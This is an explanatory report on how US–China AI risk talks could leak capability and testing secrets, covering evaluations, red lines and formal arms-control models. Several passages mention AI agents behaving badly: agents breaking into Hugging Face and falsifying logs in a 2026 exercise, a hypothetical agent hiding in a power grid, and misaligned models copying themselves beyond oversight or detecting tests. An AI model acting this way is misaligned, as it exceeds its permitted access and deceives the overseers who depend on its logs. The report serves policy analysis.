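# What US–China Talks on AI Risk Could Reveal to the Other Side

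## The US–China talks on AI risk and what could leak through them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a standing dialogue on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two countries lead the world in AI and compete over it, so officials who discuss what could go wrong come close to subjects their governments keep secret: how capable the systems are, how laboratories and agencies test them, what the people in charge fear, and at what point they would act. Officials can reveal this information without meaning to.

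Suppose an American official asks a Chinese counterpart whether Chinese laboratories have ever seen an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one) hide in an electricity company's network for weeks, moving its files whenever the defenders came close. The American has shared no documents or facts about American systems, but the Chinese official can still draw conclusions from the question. People seldom describe an attack in that much detail unless they have seen something like it, and an American would most likely have seen it in a test of an American model. The Chinese official could therefore infer that American models can probably do this or come close, that American testers look for it, and that Washington is worried enough to raise it with a rival. Alternatively, American intelligence may have caught a Chinese model doing it, which would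 give Beijing a reason to look for the source of that intelligence. The American would also learn something about Chinese models or testing if the Chinese official instantly replied "never" or asked how the agent moved its files.

An American might reveal nothing by asking about a different attack, a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents, because newspaper readers in Beijing have already heard of one. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, included Reuters' account of the attack in its report on the planned talks.

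### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, noted this agreement when the subject came up again two years later.

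Under Donald Trump, AI risk moved into the trade talks. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the joint results of the May and September meetings, alongside a tariff deal and a longer trade truce. The AI talks took shape in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of trade consultations, just before the Washington summit. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism and said follow-up would stay within it. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super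 intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American side arrived with a proposal for an alert system covering AI incidents that threaten national security.

Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both. On 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. The Chinese State Council announced the same plans a day later, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Neither text sets rules on what the participants may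 say or must protect.

The two governments also set different limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and called the talks with Washington part of a relationship of strategic stability. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

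Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, Beijing's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Bessent went further on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quoted him as saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement, and Centrum.cz found that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The agreement may be the most consequential thing the two presidents said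 about AI, but outsiders have only the American side's account of it.

It is not publicly established whether the dialogue itself met in November. Around 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and that their teams had already discussed the agenda, participants and topics. Three days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still had a caption placing the next session in November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear and said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

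The dialogue also depends on the trade relationship it is part of. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Beijing has so far held off, and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

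The officials have had few formal occasions to reveal anything: the session in New York, the summits, and a November session that may not have taken place. Preparing for talks also reveals information, because a government that proposes a topic or asks to remove one from the agenda shows the other side a little about its concerns.

### What the two governments mean to exchange

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also described a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*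 (2026), a report of the speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Earlier he had named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for the talks, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported after the September summit.

Governments have more control over what they reveal when they share testing practices than when they warn of an incident. Officials can spend weeks preparing a briefing on testing, clearing every line and leaving out whatever looks risky. They have to send a warning while something is going wrong, perhaps before they understand it, and leaving out everything sensitive may make the warning too vague to help.

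The public record leaves the channel almost entirely undefined. Stan observed that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In comments to the news agency AFP, included in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has published what a warning would contain. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

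Outside experts disagree about how wide the definition should be. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the focus to be on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

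These definitions would lead the two governments to report very different events. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have to report a runaway agent at an American laboratory even if it had harmed nobody, and the report would tell Beijing something about what the agent could do. Under Chan's, there would be nothing to report until an incident caused harm, such as a hospital outage. Reports of Sisson's research accidents would reveal the most, because these accidents happen inside laboratories and often involve models that the public has not seen.

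Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies could handle this work. On the Chinese side, Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy, made a similar proposal at a forum in Hong Kong. According to the Free Press Journal, he called for mandatory incident reporting and for the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident. Triolo was one of the few commentators to address secrecy directly. He told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

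### Leakage and its kinds

*Leakage* is the transfer of information that a government did not mean to give the other side. A warning that Washington chooses to send is not leakage, but Beijing may infer from it something Washington meant to keep secret. The term applies in both directions, since Chinese officials also have secrets that American agencies have reason to want, including whether China's best models match American ones or how far behind they are.

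*Unintended capabilities disclosure* is the leaking of information about how capable a country's AI systems are, as opposed to how they are built. From the question about the power grid, for example, the Chinese official learns what American agents can probably do, but not how to train one. *Proliferation* is the spread of knowledge of how to build more capable or more dangerous AI systems. Knowing what a rival's systems can do helps a country prepare defences, allocate money or judge how far behind it is, while knowing how to build them helps it catch up and can endanger both governments if the method reaches a criminal group. The two kinds of leak overlap somewhat, because engineers who learn that something is possible will search with more confidence for a way to do it.

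The damage from the talks depends on *marginal disclosure*, which is what a rival learns from them beyond what it already knows from publications, its own tests or espionage. American laboratories publish a good deal about their models, and Chinese engineers can use many of those models directly, so Beijing already knows much of what an American official might reveal about a released system. It is less likely to know about unreleased models or the reasons behind an official's worries. Officials also reveal their views in public. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, so Chinese officials did not need a meeting to learn that Washington holds this view.

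### Three routes

A participant may deliberately disclose information that their government did not intend to share. The motive need not be disloyalty. An American scientist who wants a sceptical Chinese delegation to take a danger seriously will feel pressure to describe the test that frightened her, because a general claim that models are becoming dangerous will not persuade people who suspect a ploy to slow them down. Chinese participants face the same pressure when they want to show that they have tested their own systems properly.

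A listener can infer a secret even from a discreet speaker, by combining what the speaker says, asks, avoids or answers too quickly with everything else the listener knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that American models can carry out the attack on the electricity network. Suppose also that an American official would ask the question half the time if the models could do it, and one time in ten if they could not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, hearing the question raises the analyst's estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56%. In general, the change depends on how much more likely the question is if the secret is true than if it is false, and on what the analyst already believed. If the analyst had already been 95% sure, the same question would have raised the estimate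 only to about 99%, a much smaller marginal disclosure.

The third route is espionage against the people who attend, which can continue long after the meeting. An intelligence service can learn from a delegation list who knows about testing and who advises whom. It can then target their phones, laptops or friendships, and a cordial professional contact gives it a reason to stay in touch. Such contact also happens outside diplomacy. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after confirming a relationship with a woman. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* described her as a suspected Chinese agent. He had returned to the post by 25 November. The suspicion remains an allegation, and it arose from the chip business, where Chinese and American executives meet constantly. Anyone who argues that official AI talks expose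 people to foreign intelligence has to show how much exposure the talks add to that.

The routes also differ by the kind of meeting. Diplomats call talks between governments *Track I*, unofficial talks that some officials attend *Track 1.5*, and talks between private experts *Track II*. The Bessent–He dialogue is Track I. Its participants work under instructions, which makes careless disclosure less likely, but a listener can treat a Treasury Secretary's question as a sign of his government's concerns. In Track II, a private researcher's question is weaker evidence of official thinking because it might reflect only curiosity. The danger of proliferation can be greater, though, because the researcher may know more about how models work than any minister does and have no government lawyer to say what she may mention.

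In practice, some private experts have government ties. Gao Wen, who spoke at the Hong Kong forum, directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Chris McGuire, who discussed the September summit at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, used to work for the US National Security Council. In a closed meeting, either would count as a private expert or something close to it, and the other side would reasonably listen for signs of what his government thinks.

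### How anyone can know

Governments keep most of what their negotiators say secret. They have even more reason to hide leaks, and they rarely disclose the ones they discover. The public evidence about leaks through AI talks is therefore indirect, and comes in several kinds.

Analysts can ask what a competent listener would learn from each topic on an agenda. This requires no access to the talks, but it shows only what could leak, not what did. Economists and political scientists build formal models of rivals who gain from sharing some information and lose from sharing too much. These models make the trade-off precise, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about the two governments. Archives cover earlier negotiations between rivals, though they open decades later and contain only what somebody wrote down. Official inquiries into suspected espionage examine particular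 cases in more depth, but they start because investigators suspect a loss, so there is much less documentation of exchanges that leaked nothing. Experiments can test whether a measuring device or cryptographic method confirms a claim without revealing the secret information behind it, usually under easier conditions than a confrontation between two suspicious states.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and need the most careful reading. Mint, citing Fox News, reported that Trump said he and Xi both want regulation of AI. VOA reported that Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A Chinese analyst who inferred American policy from either remark alone would get it wrong, and so would an outsider trying to reconstruct what the two presidents told each other.

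## What each topic on the agenda can give away

In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss in unofficial dialogues with little risk of proliferation or of unintentionally disclosing capabilities. They considered what each subject could leak. Their examples are hypothetical and rest on expert reasoning, not on observed leaks.

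Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) had already warned in *International AI safety dialogues* that these meetings might spread insights about how to build more powerful systems. They advised organisers to discourage technical specifics and keep the discussion on conceptual questions.

Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could use what it learned about a country's abilities. A rival that knew the country was far ahead in AI-assisted cyber defence could spend more on attack or compete in another field. One that knew the AI systems in the country's infrastructure were fragile could target them. A rival that was more certain about what it faced might also act more boldly. Guest and Williams expect most of their analysis to hold for Track 1.5 meetings too. In official talks like those between Bessent and He, a listener could draw the same inferences with more confidence.

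### Capability assessments

A capability assessment is a judgement of what a model can do. It often comes from *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do harmful things such as attack networks or help make a biological weapon. An official who shares a test result discloses the ability directly, and even mentioning that a test exists discloses something. Guest and Williams give the example of a developer that has started red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) for a particular dangerous ability. Other participants may take this as evidence that the developer's models could plausibly have the ability, since a developer has little reason to spend specialists' time testing for something its models obviously cannot do. They may still be wrong, for instance if the developer tests early out of caution.

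Even friendly governments have reason to hold results back. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts in an international network. Thurnherr recommends that the institutes withhold information from the network for now if it clearly includes companies' proprietary material or could clearly help someone build or misuse dangerous models if it leaked, although they might share it with a particular trusted ally. Pre-release test results fall into this group until the developer releases the model. After that, they fall into a "gray area," and the institutes should decide case by case whether to share them. Thurnherr had cooperating institutes in mind, so a government facing a rival would presumably be stricter.

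A vaguer report gives less away. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests reporting only that a model has passed a certain danger threshold, and setting the threshold high so that the report contains no fine detail. The other side learns only that the model can do at least that much. This works less well if the two governments agree to report every crossing, because the absence of a report then reveals that no model has reached the threshold.

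*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on the abilities of internal models. Each government could then judge whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system, which would help them decide when both should hold back. But Beijing would have little reason to believe an American statement about a secret model without knowing how the Americans tested it, and explaining the test also carries risks.

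### Evaluation methods

To find out the most a model can do, testers may try many ways of wording a task, give the model extra tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. These methods are called *capability elicitation*. Sharing them can give away capabilities, because a method that brings out an ability in a test can also bring it out elsewhere. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their models. If an American tester tells a Chinese counterpart how to get a model to find its way through a hospital's network, the counterpart learns how to produce that ability as well as how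 to test for it.

For this reason, Guest and Williams consider it safer to share methods for testing *evasive* capabilities with a rival than methods for testing *offensive* ones. Offensive capabilities are those a state could use against an enemy, such as knowing how to build biological weapons. Evasive capabilities would help a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, to escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server outside the developer's control. A rival might use an offensive capability as soon as it had one, but it is harder to see how a state could direct a model that no human can oversee. A rival that cannot measure its own models' offensive capabilities will also find it harder to plan around them. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test for a dangerous capability gives anyone trying to build that capability a score to improve.

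The case for sharing evasive tests is weaker now than it was in 2024. Judging by the falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack, a model that is good at hiding from its own operators may also be good at hiding from a victim, and a state could use that. Guest and Williams had already noticed a related problem with METR, an organisation that tests whether AI systems can act and copy themselves without help. Its methods might help anyone build a better agent for any purpose. There is also an argument for sharing offensive tests with a rival that is likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to use offensive capabilities, because the state that shares them might be safer if its rival tested well. Guest and Williams mention this possibility but do not analyse it.

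Practical advice can reveal a capability without helping the other side acquire it. Suppose an American tester recommends giving an agent at least three days for a network-attack test, because most successful attempts come on the second day. A Chinese tester whose agents give up within an hour cannot use this advice, but she learns that American agents can keep working for days. She could also reveal something by asking how to stop an agent from noticing that it is in a simulation, because the question would suggest that Chinese agents do notice. Guest and Williams note more generally that some findings about testing matter only to people whose models have reached a certain level. Other methods work only on models with a particular internal design, so discussing them can show what design the speaker's country uses.

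Governments can share much about testing without revealing these details. Thurnherr would let the institutes freely share standards for which models to test and how, as well as the software that runs evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues likewise see little danger in sharing general testing platforms such as Inspect, which the British institute built, and Singapore's Project Moonshot. The sensitive parts are the tasks and elicitation methods that testers load into these platforms. Early designs also exist for testing environments that keep the test data private.

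### Priorities

A government reveals something by what it chooses to stress. Guest and Williams describe participants who insist that governments should concentrate on biological weapons designed by AI. Others at the table might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that AI has become better at designing them. If participants mostly describe catastrophes that begin with cyberattacks, others might draw the same conclusion about AI's cyber capabilities.

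As with the question about the electricity network, the size of the effect depends on how often a delegation would raise the subject anyway. Suppose a Chinese listener thinks there is a 20% chance that American models can give expert help with a biological weapon. She also believes that an American delegation would raise the subject 60% of the time if its country had such a model, and 20% of the time if it did not, perhaps because of a scare in the newspapers. Out of 100 imaginary delegations, 20 come from a country with such a model, and 12 of those raise the subject. Of the other 80, 16 raise it too. Since 12 of the 28 delegations that raise the subject come from a country with such a model, hearing it raised increases her estimate from 20% to about 43%.

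If the agenda had fixed the subject in advance, every delegation would discuss it, with or without the capability. The listener would learn nothing from hearing it raised, and her estimate would stay at 20%. She could still learn from what the Americans said about the subject, or from which side had proposed it. Without a fixed agenda, she would also learn from silence. Of the 72 delegations that do not raise the subject, 8 have the capability, so her estimate would fall to about 11%.

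These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often delegations raise a subject they have a secret about. Raising a subject that everyone is already discussing reveals much less. If delegations without the capability would raise the subject half the time, the listener's estimate would rise only to about 23%. General remarks about AI and cyberattacks are now probably close to this case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, has noted that leading American models have already found security weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent has publicly warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

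Even at 43%, the listener would be wrong more often than right if she concluded that the Americans had the capability. Such mistakes may matter as much as accurate leaks, because a country that overestimates its rival may race to match capabilities that do not exist. In an appendix, Guest and Williams suggest that governments short of information probably tend to overestimate, since security agencies often plan for the worst case. They also give evidence of underestimation, noting that many governments seem to have been surprised by how good ChatGPT was. Talks could reduce or worsen either error. Participants might hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can check, but unofficial dialogues also have a reputation for correcting misconceptions. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to find out whether they came away with a distorted impression.

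### Red lines

A *red line* is a capability or action that a government or expert group says must not be reached or taken. Guest and Williams count red lines among the safer subjects, and experts from both countries had already agreed on some in unofficial dialogues by 2024. A broad prohibition reveals little, because a government can support it whatever its models can do. For example, Biden and Xi issued a 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither side had to describe its nuclear systems to the other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a 2026 Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander, argues that each government believed for its own reasons that humans should stay in control, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so.

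Disputes over the exact wording would be more revealing. Suppose one side proposes a ban on AI agents that can work inside a foreign network for more than a week without human help, and the other wants the limit to be a month. The first side will wonder whether the other already has an agent that lasts two weeks, and the second will wonder why the first chose a week. Guest and Williams do not discuss this kind of bargaining, but their reasoning about priorities applies to it. They do say that experts could discuss red lines better if they cited experiments on unreleased models, but that doing so would increase the risk of leaks.

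*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names carefully defined risk thresholds as something developers may find it in their own interest to share, even with competitors. The paper summarises an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic, all in a personal capacity. Sharing a threshold does not reveal how close a country's models are to it. To apply it, though, the two sides would need to agree on how to measure models against it, which would mean discussing evaluation methods.

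### Internal concerns

Internal concerns are worries that the people who build, test or oversee AI systems have not made public. They are often the most useful thing a participant could share, since they may come from problems that nobody outside has seen. According to Guest and Williams, it is hard to describe a safety problem in an unreleased model without revealing something about how the model works and what it can do. They also warn that if a government explains why it is developing a certain kind of AI, it might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding but might also reveal the country's strategy.

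A change in behaviour can reveal a concern that nobody has mentioned. If a developer suddenly tightens its safeguards, a listener may conclude that its models have become much more dangerous. Guest and Williams illustrate this with an early version of the safety policy of Anthropic, an American AI company. Once models reached a higher danger level, the policy required extra precautions, including stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), limits on who could see certain information, and controls on how employees used the model. Outsiders would struggle to see most of these changes, so mentioning them at a dialogue could reveal something new.

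The same remark could reveal more about China. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open source, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. If a Chinese official mentioned that a laboratory was keeping its newest model's weights under guard, an American would find that more surprising than the same news about a company that never publishes its weights, and would have more reason to suspect a jump in capability. But the laboratory might have a commercial reason, such as a decision to start charging for the model.

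Discussing some concerns can reveal a country's weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues describe a joint project to estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers might need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival. Reports of past attacks carry a similar risk. Thurnherr says institutes should not share detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies by default, even within the network, because a leak could help someone steal a model. Less detailed reports might be acceptable, and Thurnherr would let the institutes freely discuss what counts as an AI incident. This suggests that the US and China could agree on a definition of an incident for their channel with little risk, but would have to be careful about what they wrote in each warning.

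### Safer topics and their conditions

Guest and Williams group their lower-risk topics under seven themes and explain what would make each of them riskier.

| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, evaluations, outside audits and red teaming; company safety frameworks | Non-public technical detail, or news that a particular developer has just adopted a practice |
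| National rules | Lessons from regulation; which risks a country can handle alone | Saying which risks are most urgent; explaining government intentions |
| International rules | Which risks need international action; new institutions; red lines | Citing experiments on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research; joint institutions; sharing AI's benefits safely | Details that help someone get around a protection, such as how a developer secures model weights |
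| Safety risks | How an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe; published research | Problems seen in unreleased models; heavy stress on one kind of catastrophe |
| Technical safety | Safe interaction between AI systems; keeping systems from seeking power; detecting unusual behaviour | Methods that depend on the details of a particular system |
| Evaluations | Rules for auditors and their access to models; how to test for evasive capabilities | Tests for offensive capabilities; findings that matter only for models at a certain level |

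Most of these ratings depend on two conditions. Participants should not discuss non-public technical details of AI systems, to avoid proliferation, or non-public information about what those systems can do, to avoid revealing capabilities unintentionally. The conditions remove much of the risk, because almost any subject is fairly safe if everyone sticks to published information. But Guest and Williams concede that several of the discussions would be more productive if participants could go beyond it.

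The technical safety topics were chosen with special care because many safety methods also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model easier to steer, which can also make it more useful to a military. By contrast, methods that keep a model from seeking power may make it less capable at some tasks, so a rival would gain little by copying them. Sharing filters that block harmful requests could aid censorship. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and an American who shares a way to block questions about weapons may also be helping to block political ones.

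A low rating in Guest and Williams's paper means only that the discussion itself is unlikely to leak much. They did not consider espionage against the people who attend. They also did not assess whether the dialogues are worth holding, how much a government should give up in safety benefits to avoid leaks, or whether American export controls on China belong on the agenda.

### Research that rivals could share

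Joint research could leak more than conversation, since participants may exchange software or gain access to each other's systems. Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical AI safety would be least risky for geopolitical rivals to work on together, and identified four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up with the leading country, or expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the infrastructure in the cyberattack example. It could also let a rival do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

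The group then considered these risks for four areas of research: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. *Verification mechanisms* are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. *Protocols* are written procedures and shared best practices. The group judged cooperation on these two to be less difficult than on infrastructure and evaluations, but it did not advise against cooperating on those.

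Verification came out well mainly because it confirms something that one side has already claimed. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model could expose a secret, but checking its claim to have used a particular dataset need only produce a yes or no. Learning to check such claims is also unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. But inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also see how its owners protect it, and researchers who want to build checks into the chips may need to know a lot about the other side's hardware. A rival could also build a flaw into the checking system and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

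Protocols did well because they mostly put into writing what everyone already knows. The parties can agree on how a developer should report an incident without revealing anything new or accessing each other's models. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to gain an advantage over competitors. Bucknall and colleagues and Thurnherr both favour this area, which includes the incident definitions that the US–China channel will need anyway.

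Shared infrastructure and evaluations raised more concerns. A rival could tamper with a shared computing cluster or use it to build dangerous systems. Joint evaluations could spread methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, reveal sensitive knowledge about subjects such as cyberattacks, and give foreign testers special access to a model. The risks are much smaller for tests of whether a model produces false or biased content and for basic research into what makes an evaluation reliable.

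The group did not rate the benefits of each area, so the areas it favours are the safest but not necessarily the most valuable. Its ratings are expert judgements, like those of Guest and Williams, and they come from a fairly small circle. Thurnherr and Saad Siddiqui are both in the group, and Guest and Williams thank Siddiqui for help with their appendix on overestimates. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may miss things Beijing would consider sensitive.

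### Newer rankings

The Singapore document is the nearest thing to a Chinese response. It adopts Bucknall and colleagues' idea that rivals share an interest in some kinds of safety research, and gives certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples. It is therefore somewhat more hopeful about evaluations, but it also warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

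*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents to see where American and Chinese concerns overlap. It found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, and weak overlap on risk assessments and information disclosure. Overlap shows what the two sides might be willing to discuss, but not what they would reveal by doing so.

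In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated 12 topics, some from Siddiqui and colleagues' list, on how valuable they were and how likely official talks were to make progress on them. Four topics had the highest combined scores: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three scored well because the two governments' interests generally align there and experts can discuss them in technical terms.

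The survey collected the opinions of only 13 people, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, and its questions did not cover leakage. The former officials were much more pessimistic than the others. They gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Cooperating on software could itself be revealing, because a list of the weaknesses a model has found shows how good it is at finding them.

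The topics practitioners favour are therefore often those that Guest and Williams would handle most cautiously. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to start with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. They propose that each side share its testing protocols and red-teaming methods, but do not discuss what these might reveal. Tests of whether a model makes harmful mistakes are unlikely to be very sensitive, but tests of whether it can help with a weapon are offensive evaluations. The two governments could still compare who conducts such tests, how much access the testers get and what happens when a model fails, without describing the tasks or how the testers got the model to show the capability.

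How much detail the two governments go into will also depend on whom they send. MacCarthy and Schonander write that in Geneva in 2024 the United States brought technical experts, China brought political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. They want both governments to send technical experts next time. That would probably make the talks more useful, but engineers who have run tests could accidentally reveal results that diplomats have never seen.

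## What formal models say about sharing secrets with a rival

Guest and Williams left open how much leakage a government should accept in exchange for the benefits of talking. Formal models address versions of that question using simplified games, in which the modeller states exactly what each player wants, knows and can do. Most were built to study weapons, but their logic also applies to talks about AI.

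### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals arm when they could often negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Military spending took about 2.2% of world output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could let its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. They would catch cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other.

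According to Coe and Vaynman, states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which information that proves compliance can also help a rival attack or compete.

In one model, a state that might arm faces a state that might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as starting a war or building up its own forces, or offers a settlement of their disputes. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still pay for new weapons in secret. If the effort succeeds, which happens with some probability, it can demand better terms later. Openness makes the monitoring state more likely to notice the effort, but it also improves that state's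 chances in a war or an arms race.

In a deal that depends on monitoring, the monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

Suppose two governments agree not to train AI models above a certain size. With invented numbers, a government that cheats gains 30 if nobody notices and loses 20 if the other side catches it, because the deal then ends. If monitoring catches cheating with probability *p*, the average gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. This is positive until *p* reaches 60%, so monitoring must catch cheating at least 60% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat.

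The inspecting government gains 12 by keeping the deal, but its inspectors also learn where the other side's data centres are and how the owners protect them. Suppose that each percentage point of detection brings knowledge worth 0.3 in a conflict. At 40% detection that knowledge is worth 12, so above 40% the inspecting government does better by breaking the deal. Since detection must be at least 60% and at most 40%, no level works, even though both governments would prefer the deal to a race.

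Suppose engineers invent a check that reveals half as much, so that each percentage point is worth only 0.15 to the inspecting side. The upper limit rises to 80%, and any level from 60% to 80% supports a deal. The new check doesn't have to catch more cheating, but it must reveal less for the same assurance. Devices called information barriers aim to do this by showing inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Reducing the temptation to cheat also helps. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 30, monitoring would need to catch only a third of it, which is within the original 40% limit.

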